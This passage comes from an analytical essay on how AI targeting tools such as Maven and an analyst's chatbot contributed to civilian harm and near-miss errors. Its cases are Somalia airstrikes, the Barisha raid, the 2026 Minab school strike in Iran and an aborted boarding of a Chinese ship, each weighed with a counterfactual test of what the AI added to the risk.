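Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but with numbers this small the difference could easily have arisen by chance.

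Deaths in Somalia are also difficult to count. Airwars relies on local reports, and most of its records from before 2019 come from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, according to its page *US Forces in Somalia*. The page gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths since 2007 from strikes that the United States declared or probably carried out. The two minimums in the comparison add up to 104 in only four years, so the comparison must use broader criteria or revised records. The official figures are no more reliable. Somaliland Current's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* reported that in early 2020 US Africa Command accepted responsibility for only two civilian casualties in more than a decade.

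The greatest difficulty is that the rules changed in the same year as the technology. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The Nation's *Death From Above* adds that Africa Command could now attack anyone it judged to be a member of the militant group al-Shabaab. Previously, the person also had to threaten the United States. Other agencies had less say, and lower-ranking commanders could approve strikes. Donald Bolduc, the retired general who led American special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof "changed dramatically".

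Looser rules would probably produce more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike even without any software. Africa Command's leader had asked for the looser rules, so commanders and politicians chose them. Maven may also have had little influence at first, because the drone analysts who tried it there soon stopped using it.

The rules took effect nine months before Maven arrived, so Airwars could run a better test by comparing those nine months, when the new rules applied but there was no AI, to the two years that followed. Nine months may include too few strikes for a conclusive result, but a large jump after December would be harder to blame on the rules. The existing comparison can't rule out a benefit from Maven either, because looser rules could have hidden one.

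The campaign has since grown. Common Dreams cites a count of 63 American strikes in 2019, compared with 48 in all eight years of Barack Obama's presidency. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports a new record by 1 December. Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, which will make it even harder to compare the latest strikes with earlier ones.

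### The vehicle at Barisha

One case has a direct account of what the software contributed. On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, in north-western Syria. Most of their surveillance was trained on the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts from Manson's book that Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it.

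Helicopters fired on the vehicle. Barakat, a 35-year-old father of five, later told the American broadcaster NPR that two friends had been driving him home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

Maven correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, which is what its supporters want it to do. Nothing in the account suggests that it identified the people inside as fighters. The commander made that judgement during a raid, when an unexplained vehicle nearby could have been carrying reinforcements. If Barakat's account is true, better detection led to a false alarm, and two people would have lived if Maven had also missed the vehicle.

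This can happen wherever software improves detection more than identification. A crew that expects an attack may mistake each new object on the screen for one, and it has no extra people or cameras to identify the object. On another night, the same detection might have saved the raiding party. A force can make that outcome more likely by adding ways to check what the software finds, such as a second drone that can follow a vehicle for a few minutes.

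### What happens to the time saved

Supporters of AI reply that faster software can give people more time to think. The IDF says its tools let staff concentrate on "assessment, verification, and decision-making". By Drew Cukor's estimate, staffs spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data, so an analyst with an hour for one target would gather for 58 minutes and analyse for two. If software cuts the gathering to eight minutes per target, the analyst can spend the other 52 minutes on analysis. But the software doesn't determine whether the analyst does this or uses the hour to handle two targets with 22 minutes of analysis each, or six with the same two minutes as before.

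Checking the software's conclusions may use up some of the time it saves. Amoroso and colleagues make this argument about nuclear early warning, where a missile may arrive in less than 30 minutes. Supporters hope that AI will analyse the sensor data faster and leave leaders more time to decide. But even a very accurate system could raise a rare false alarm, and the consequences could be so terrible that someone would have to check its conclusion. That check may take as long as the software saved. Officers also had to check warnings before AI, as Petrov did in 1983, so only the extra checking should be counted as a drawback of the software. This could still take considerable time if nobody can see how the system reached its answer.

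CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", noting that analysts can quickly confirm or reject the AI's labels. But this also makes it easy for analysts to approve a label without checking it. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

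No armed force appears to have published evidence that it used the time saved for more careful checking. The figures armed forces release are for targets struck, staff saved and minutes cut. In Gaza, according to the Post's sources, the army reduced its checks as the supply of targets grew. To show that its checking had become more careful, a force could publish the average time analysts spent on each target before and after the software arrived, and the share of recommendations they rejected. If a system is wrong about one target in ten and analysts reject only one in 100, they miss at least nine-tenths of its errors.

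## Two disputed cases from the 2026 Iran war

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people. That spring, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because they wrongly believed it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. AI had some part in both incidents. Some commentators have blamed the AI, and others have blamed the people who used it.

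One way to judge between them is to imagine the same events with only the AI removed, and ask whether the mistake would still have arisen, whether it would have spread to the people who acted on it, and whether somebody would have caught it. The answers can differ, since software that had no part in creating an error may still deliver it to a commander, or lead staff to skip the check that would have caught it. Any answer involves guesses about events that never happened. Most of the evidence also comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to protect themselves or their offices.

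### The school at Minab

The building of the Shajareh Tayyebeh school once belonged to an Iranian naval base. In March the Washington Post used satellite images to date the separation, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* carried the findings. A wall had stood between the school and the base since 2015, the school had its own entrance by early 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth in 2017. By 2018, satellite images showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a newsletter article summarising later Bloomberg reporting.

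The American target record was not updated when the building changed. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps the main target database, which assigns each place a number and an office responsible for its entry. For the school, that office was probably either the agency itself or Central Command's intelligence staff. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the volume of data might have overwhelmed the analysts.

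The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises what the Los Angeles Times learned about the target database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the Minab site had changed and recorded this in a different tool that was not connected to the database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

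The New York Times reported that the images used for targeting were seven years old. Images from 2019 should already have shown the football pitch and the painted walls, so their age can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps nobody looked at them closely, or perhaps people saw a naval facility because they expected one.

In July CNN reported that the platform staff use to develop targets also displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources said people had bypassed these warnings for "expediency", and that this had directly contributed to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). One source said officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened.

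It is unclear when the school first went on a target list. Planners added hundreds of places in the weeks before the war, but a former senior defence official told the Post it would be surprising if the site had not already been on one. Early accounts differed on what the planners thought the building was. One person said they had identified it as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area.

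The school was one of more than 1,000 targets that day. The provincial governor said the missiles hit it at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing began. A father who had come to collect his two sons, both of whom died, said it was hit after 11:20.

The death toll is also uncertain. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, while a UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died. Iranian state media have reported at least 175 dead and, separately, a count of 168 children and 14 teachers. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, though Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

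### Who blamed what

On 11 March the New York Times reported that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault, possibly because of outdated target data. A week later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. His sources, who included former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, described the site as a "deliberate target", meaning one that staff select in advance. They said the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets.

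Albergotti goes further and argues that AI probably wouldn't have made this mistake. Software can compare more images and search more public records than analysts have time for, including the Iranian business listings where Reuters found the school. This is a good argument for using AI to check targets, but it doesn't show what the AI already in use did at Minab.

In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for that AI, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* summarises their account. They said military records still labelled the school as an Iranian Revolutionary Guards facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. Preparing a list of proposed targets took minutes with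 Maven, compared with hours in earlier conflicts.

Erfan adds that some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. If so, this was automation bias by omission. No specialist in civilian harm assessed the site either. The Pentagon had cut its staff for such work by about 90 per cent on the orders of the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one.

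Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company is right about the data, which the military maintains. But if some users thought Maven would identify deficiencies, somebody had failed to explain that it wouldn't. That could have been Palantir, whoever trained the staff, or both.

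In all these accounts, the target record was out of date. They differ on how much Maven had to do with fixed targets. Albergotti's sources thought it had little to do with them, while the Post and Bloomberg reported that it suggested them. It is also unclear why staff relied on Maven for a warning if their own platform already showed warnings. The staff who relied on Maven and those who saw the warnings may have been different people using different programs. Or the warnings may have been so general that staff had learned to click past them and expected a more specific one if an entry was really wrong.

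The Pentagon's report could settle some of this, but as of 23 October 2026 the Pentagon had neither published it nor announced a release date. Officials had told Bloomberg a month earlier that it had been almost complete for months. Jason Crow, a member of Congress, had asked Hegseth to name a date by 26 October. According to Bloomberg, senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections.

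### Minab without Maven

The outdated record would have existed without AI. Iran walled off the school about two years before the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, and a similar failure to update records led American bombers to hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

Without Maven, the mistake might still have spread from the database to the missile crews, depending on how many targets American forces had to strike. If they still had to strike 1,000 on the first day, the same staff would have had to prepare the list by hand, with even less time to check it, and the school would probably have stayed on it. But if Maven made it possible to strike ten times as many targets, as CSIS says, the force might have struck only 100 without it. Many sites would have had to wait, and planners would have had more reason to choose those with the best evidence.

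The smaller list is the fairer comparison, because commanders would have faced the same war but could not have fought it as fast. Even then, missiles might still have hit the school. They hit it within an hour or two of the start of the bombing, which suggests that planners gave the site some priority, so it could have been among the first 100 as well.

But even a short delay might have saved the children, whether or not anyone caught the mistake. On the first morning they were still at school, and parents were hurrying to fetch them. A day later the building would probably have been empty.

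It is uncertain whether anyone would have caught the mistake without Maven. American doctrine makes vetting a target's intelligence optional. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting before the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

Albergotti describes a further check in which people review each target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice anything odd, they can have software compare new satellite images with older ones. This procedure was badly suited to catching an outdated record. A comparison would have revealed the new walls and entrance, but reviewers would have asked for one only if they had already noticed something wrong.

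Comparing images for every target would have been feasible. If each comparison took an analyst half an hour, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 analysts. The two armed forces had spent thousands of hours building their lists. Staff could have made the check weeks earlier if a commander had insisted on it, so the hurry of the first day doesn't explain the omission.

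The best evidence that AI added risk at Minab is the report that staff expected Maven to find bad data. Without the software they could not have expected this, and some might have checked the data themselves. But other people had already bypassed explicit warnings, and they might not have checked anyway. The report's sources also took part in a review of their own organisation, which may have found it convenient to put some of the blame on a program. On the available evidence, AI did not create the mistake, but it probably made the mistake easier to pass on and may have made people less likely to catch it.

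### More AI as the remedy

Central Command responded partly by expanding its use of AI. It has worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to the Maven software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises another Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The command has also added more public information to its targeting process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

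Checking public information may be the most valuable change. A program that rechecked the school against the same military database would have found the same wrong entry. If it had also searched maps and business listings, it would have had evidence from people who knew the building was a school.

How much the new checks help will depend on whether people keep making their own. Suppose ten targets on a list are out of date, and analysts working alone find five. If new software finds eight and the analysts check as carefully as before, together they will miss only one on average. If the analysts stop checking, two will get through, which is still better than five. But if the software finds only four and the analysts stop checking, six will get through, one more than before the force had the software. Central Command has not published how often Maven's new checks find a bad entry, so outsiders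 can't tell which case is closest to the truth.

Maven also can't correct the military's official databases. If an analyst removes a school from one list after a warning, the old database entry can put it on another list later unless somebody updates it. The analyst who spotted the change at Minab in 2019 had the right information, but it went into an unconnected tool. A better detector would not have helped if its findings had gone to the same place. Nothing in The Yeshiva World's summary suggests that Central Command has rebuilt its civilian-harm team.

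### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the second incident in September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An intelligence report that circulated across the American military during the war claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and it "immediately set off alarm bells".

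The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) relays the account of CNN's sources. The analyst entered intelligence about the ship's manifest, its cargo list, into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

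Four people told CNN that the military had prepared to intercept the ship. Two of them said that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said that aircraft were already in the air, according to the CNN passage quoted in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the boarding. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war".

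That last remark is one person's opinion. A boarding might have led to shooting, but it might also have ended with a search and an angry protest from Beijing. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN also did not say where the ship was bound.

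The missing facts make the removal test harder to apply. If the cargo was industrial equipment that a nuclear programme could also use, an analyst reading the manifest without AI could easily have made the same mistake. If it was furniture, the mistake is much easier to attribute to the chatbot. The wording of the analyst's question would also matter, because language models tend to produce answers that agree with the user. Asking whether the goods could be nuclear components might have produced a different answer from asking what they were.

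American officials have made very similar mistakes without AI. In 1993 they said a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it for weeks, until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port. The inspectors found none of the chemicals.

In August 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, the United States fired cruise missiles at Khartoum and destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory, which had supplied much of Sudan's medicine. Officials had relied heavily on a soil sample that they said contained an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. Nobody has since produced convincing evidence that the factory made weapons.

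So faulty intelligence of this kind can arise, spread and lead to a missile strike without a chatbot. But Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution and used to be an Air Force intelligence officer, thinks AI makes it more likely. "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers," she says in Keating's *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (2026). Bad officers, in her account, don't tell colleagues how uncertain their information is and don't ask where it came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier for them to be confident and much harder for them to see the sources.

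If CNN's account is right, this mistake began with the chatbot. Without it, the analyst would have had to identify the goods unaided or ask a specialist in nuclear equipment. Either could have led to an error, but a specialist would have been a second person who could object. The chatbot let the analyst reach a conclusion alone, perhaps without understanding the subject well enough to check it.

AI also made the conclusion easier to pass on by putting it in a standard report format, though an analyst can do that by hand. Officers trust the format partly because somebody has usually had to sort through the sources to produce a report in it. AI can now copy the format without that work. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

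A hypothetical example shows why readers may be slow to adjust. Suppose standard reports have been right 95 per cent of the time. Analysts then start to write one report in ten with a chatbot, and those are right only 60 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy falls to 91.5 per cent, a drop few readers would notice. But an officer who trusts a chatbot's report as much as a standard one will assume it has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, when the real chance is 40 per cent. The officer could avoid this mistake if the report stated which parts came from AI and listed the original sources. According to CNN, the American military and intelligence agencies use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

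People caught the mistake by checking the sources, which would also have worked for a report written by a person. AI may have slowed the check, because a human author can usually explain by phone why the cargo looked suspicious, whereas this analyst could only repeat the chatbot's answer.

The report on the ship received more scrutiny than the school target did. Officials were about to board a nuclear power's vessel, a single decision that many people were watching. The school was one of 1,000 targets. Spending an extra hour on the ship would have delayed one boarding, but spending an extra hour on every target in Iran would have taken 1,000 hours of staff time. Forces that check the most alarming reports and approve routine targets quickly will catch errors like the one about the ship but miss errors like the one at Minab.

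The public mostly hears about errors with visible results. It may never learn of a false report that leads only to a wasted patrol, so the known cases give little idea of how often AI causes such mistakes.

### Human error and AI error

American officials say that a person makes the final decision on every strike. If they are right, every mistaken strike involves human error, so calling it that doesn't show whether the software misled an attentive officer or the officer never looked. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final call at Minab. This is consistent with Bloomberg's reporting, which, as EconoTimes notes, described Maven as informing a human decision process.

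Calling Minab a human error can hide the software's part in it. The obvious human error is the failure to update an entry, which suggests training or disciplining the analysts responsible. But that would not help the next officer who assumes that the software has checked the records behind its recommendations. That assumption is also a human mistake, but the software could make it less likely by displaying the age of each record.

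The label "AI error" can equally hide what commanders did. In Erfan's headline, the Pentagon "blames AI", but the article lists outdated intelligence and staff cuts as well as reliance on AI. Commanders and politicians decided how many targets to strike on the first day, how many people would look for civilians, and whether staff could bypass a warning. If they treat the strike as a software fault, they can update the software without changing any of those decisions.

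Much the same is true of the ship. The chatbot gave a wrong answer, and Ynet's headline calls the incident an "AI error", but officials also sent up aircraft before anyone had examined the report's sources. The Pentagon's leaders had been pressing staff to use AI, and in January Hegseth announced a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first". *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) reports that Shen Yi, who directs a research institute on cyberspace at Fudan University, told the Global Times that the danger comes when speed takes precedence over verification. The Global Times is owned by the Chinese state and had an interest in embarrassing Washington, but Shen's remark implies that the people who decide how fast to act are responsible.

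Counting errors by label can also mislead. Keating notes that when a system becomes more automated, the total number of errors falls but people are responsible for a larger share of those that remain. Suppose an organisation has 60 errors a year from faulty equipment and 40 from its staff. Automation removes 50 of the equipment errors and changes nothing else. The staff now account for 40 of the remaining 50 errors, or 80 per cent, although they make no more mistakes than before. A general who looked only at that percentage might conclude that people were the problem and automate their work too, although the figures don't show whether a machine would do it better.

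The removal test doesn't need these labels, but it measures added risk and can't show who deserves blame. If an old target list would have sent the missiles to the school anyway, Maven made no difference to the outcome, but the people who built and used it would still have had a duty to prevent it from recommending a school.

The test can also identify several causes of the same strike. This one may have depended on an outdated entry, a bypassed warning, an absent civilian-harm team and a hurried list. If removing any one of these would have saved the school, each made the whole difference, and it makes no sense to divide responsibility into percentages that add up to 100. An investigator who stops after finding one cause will have a true explanation of the strike, but the other three will still be there when the staff prepare their next list.
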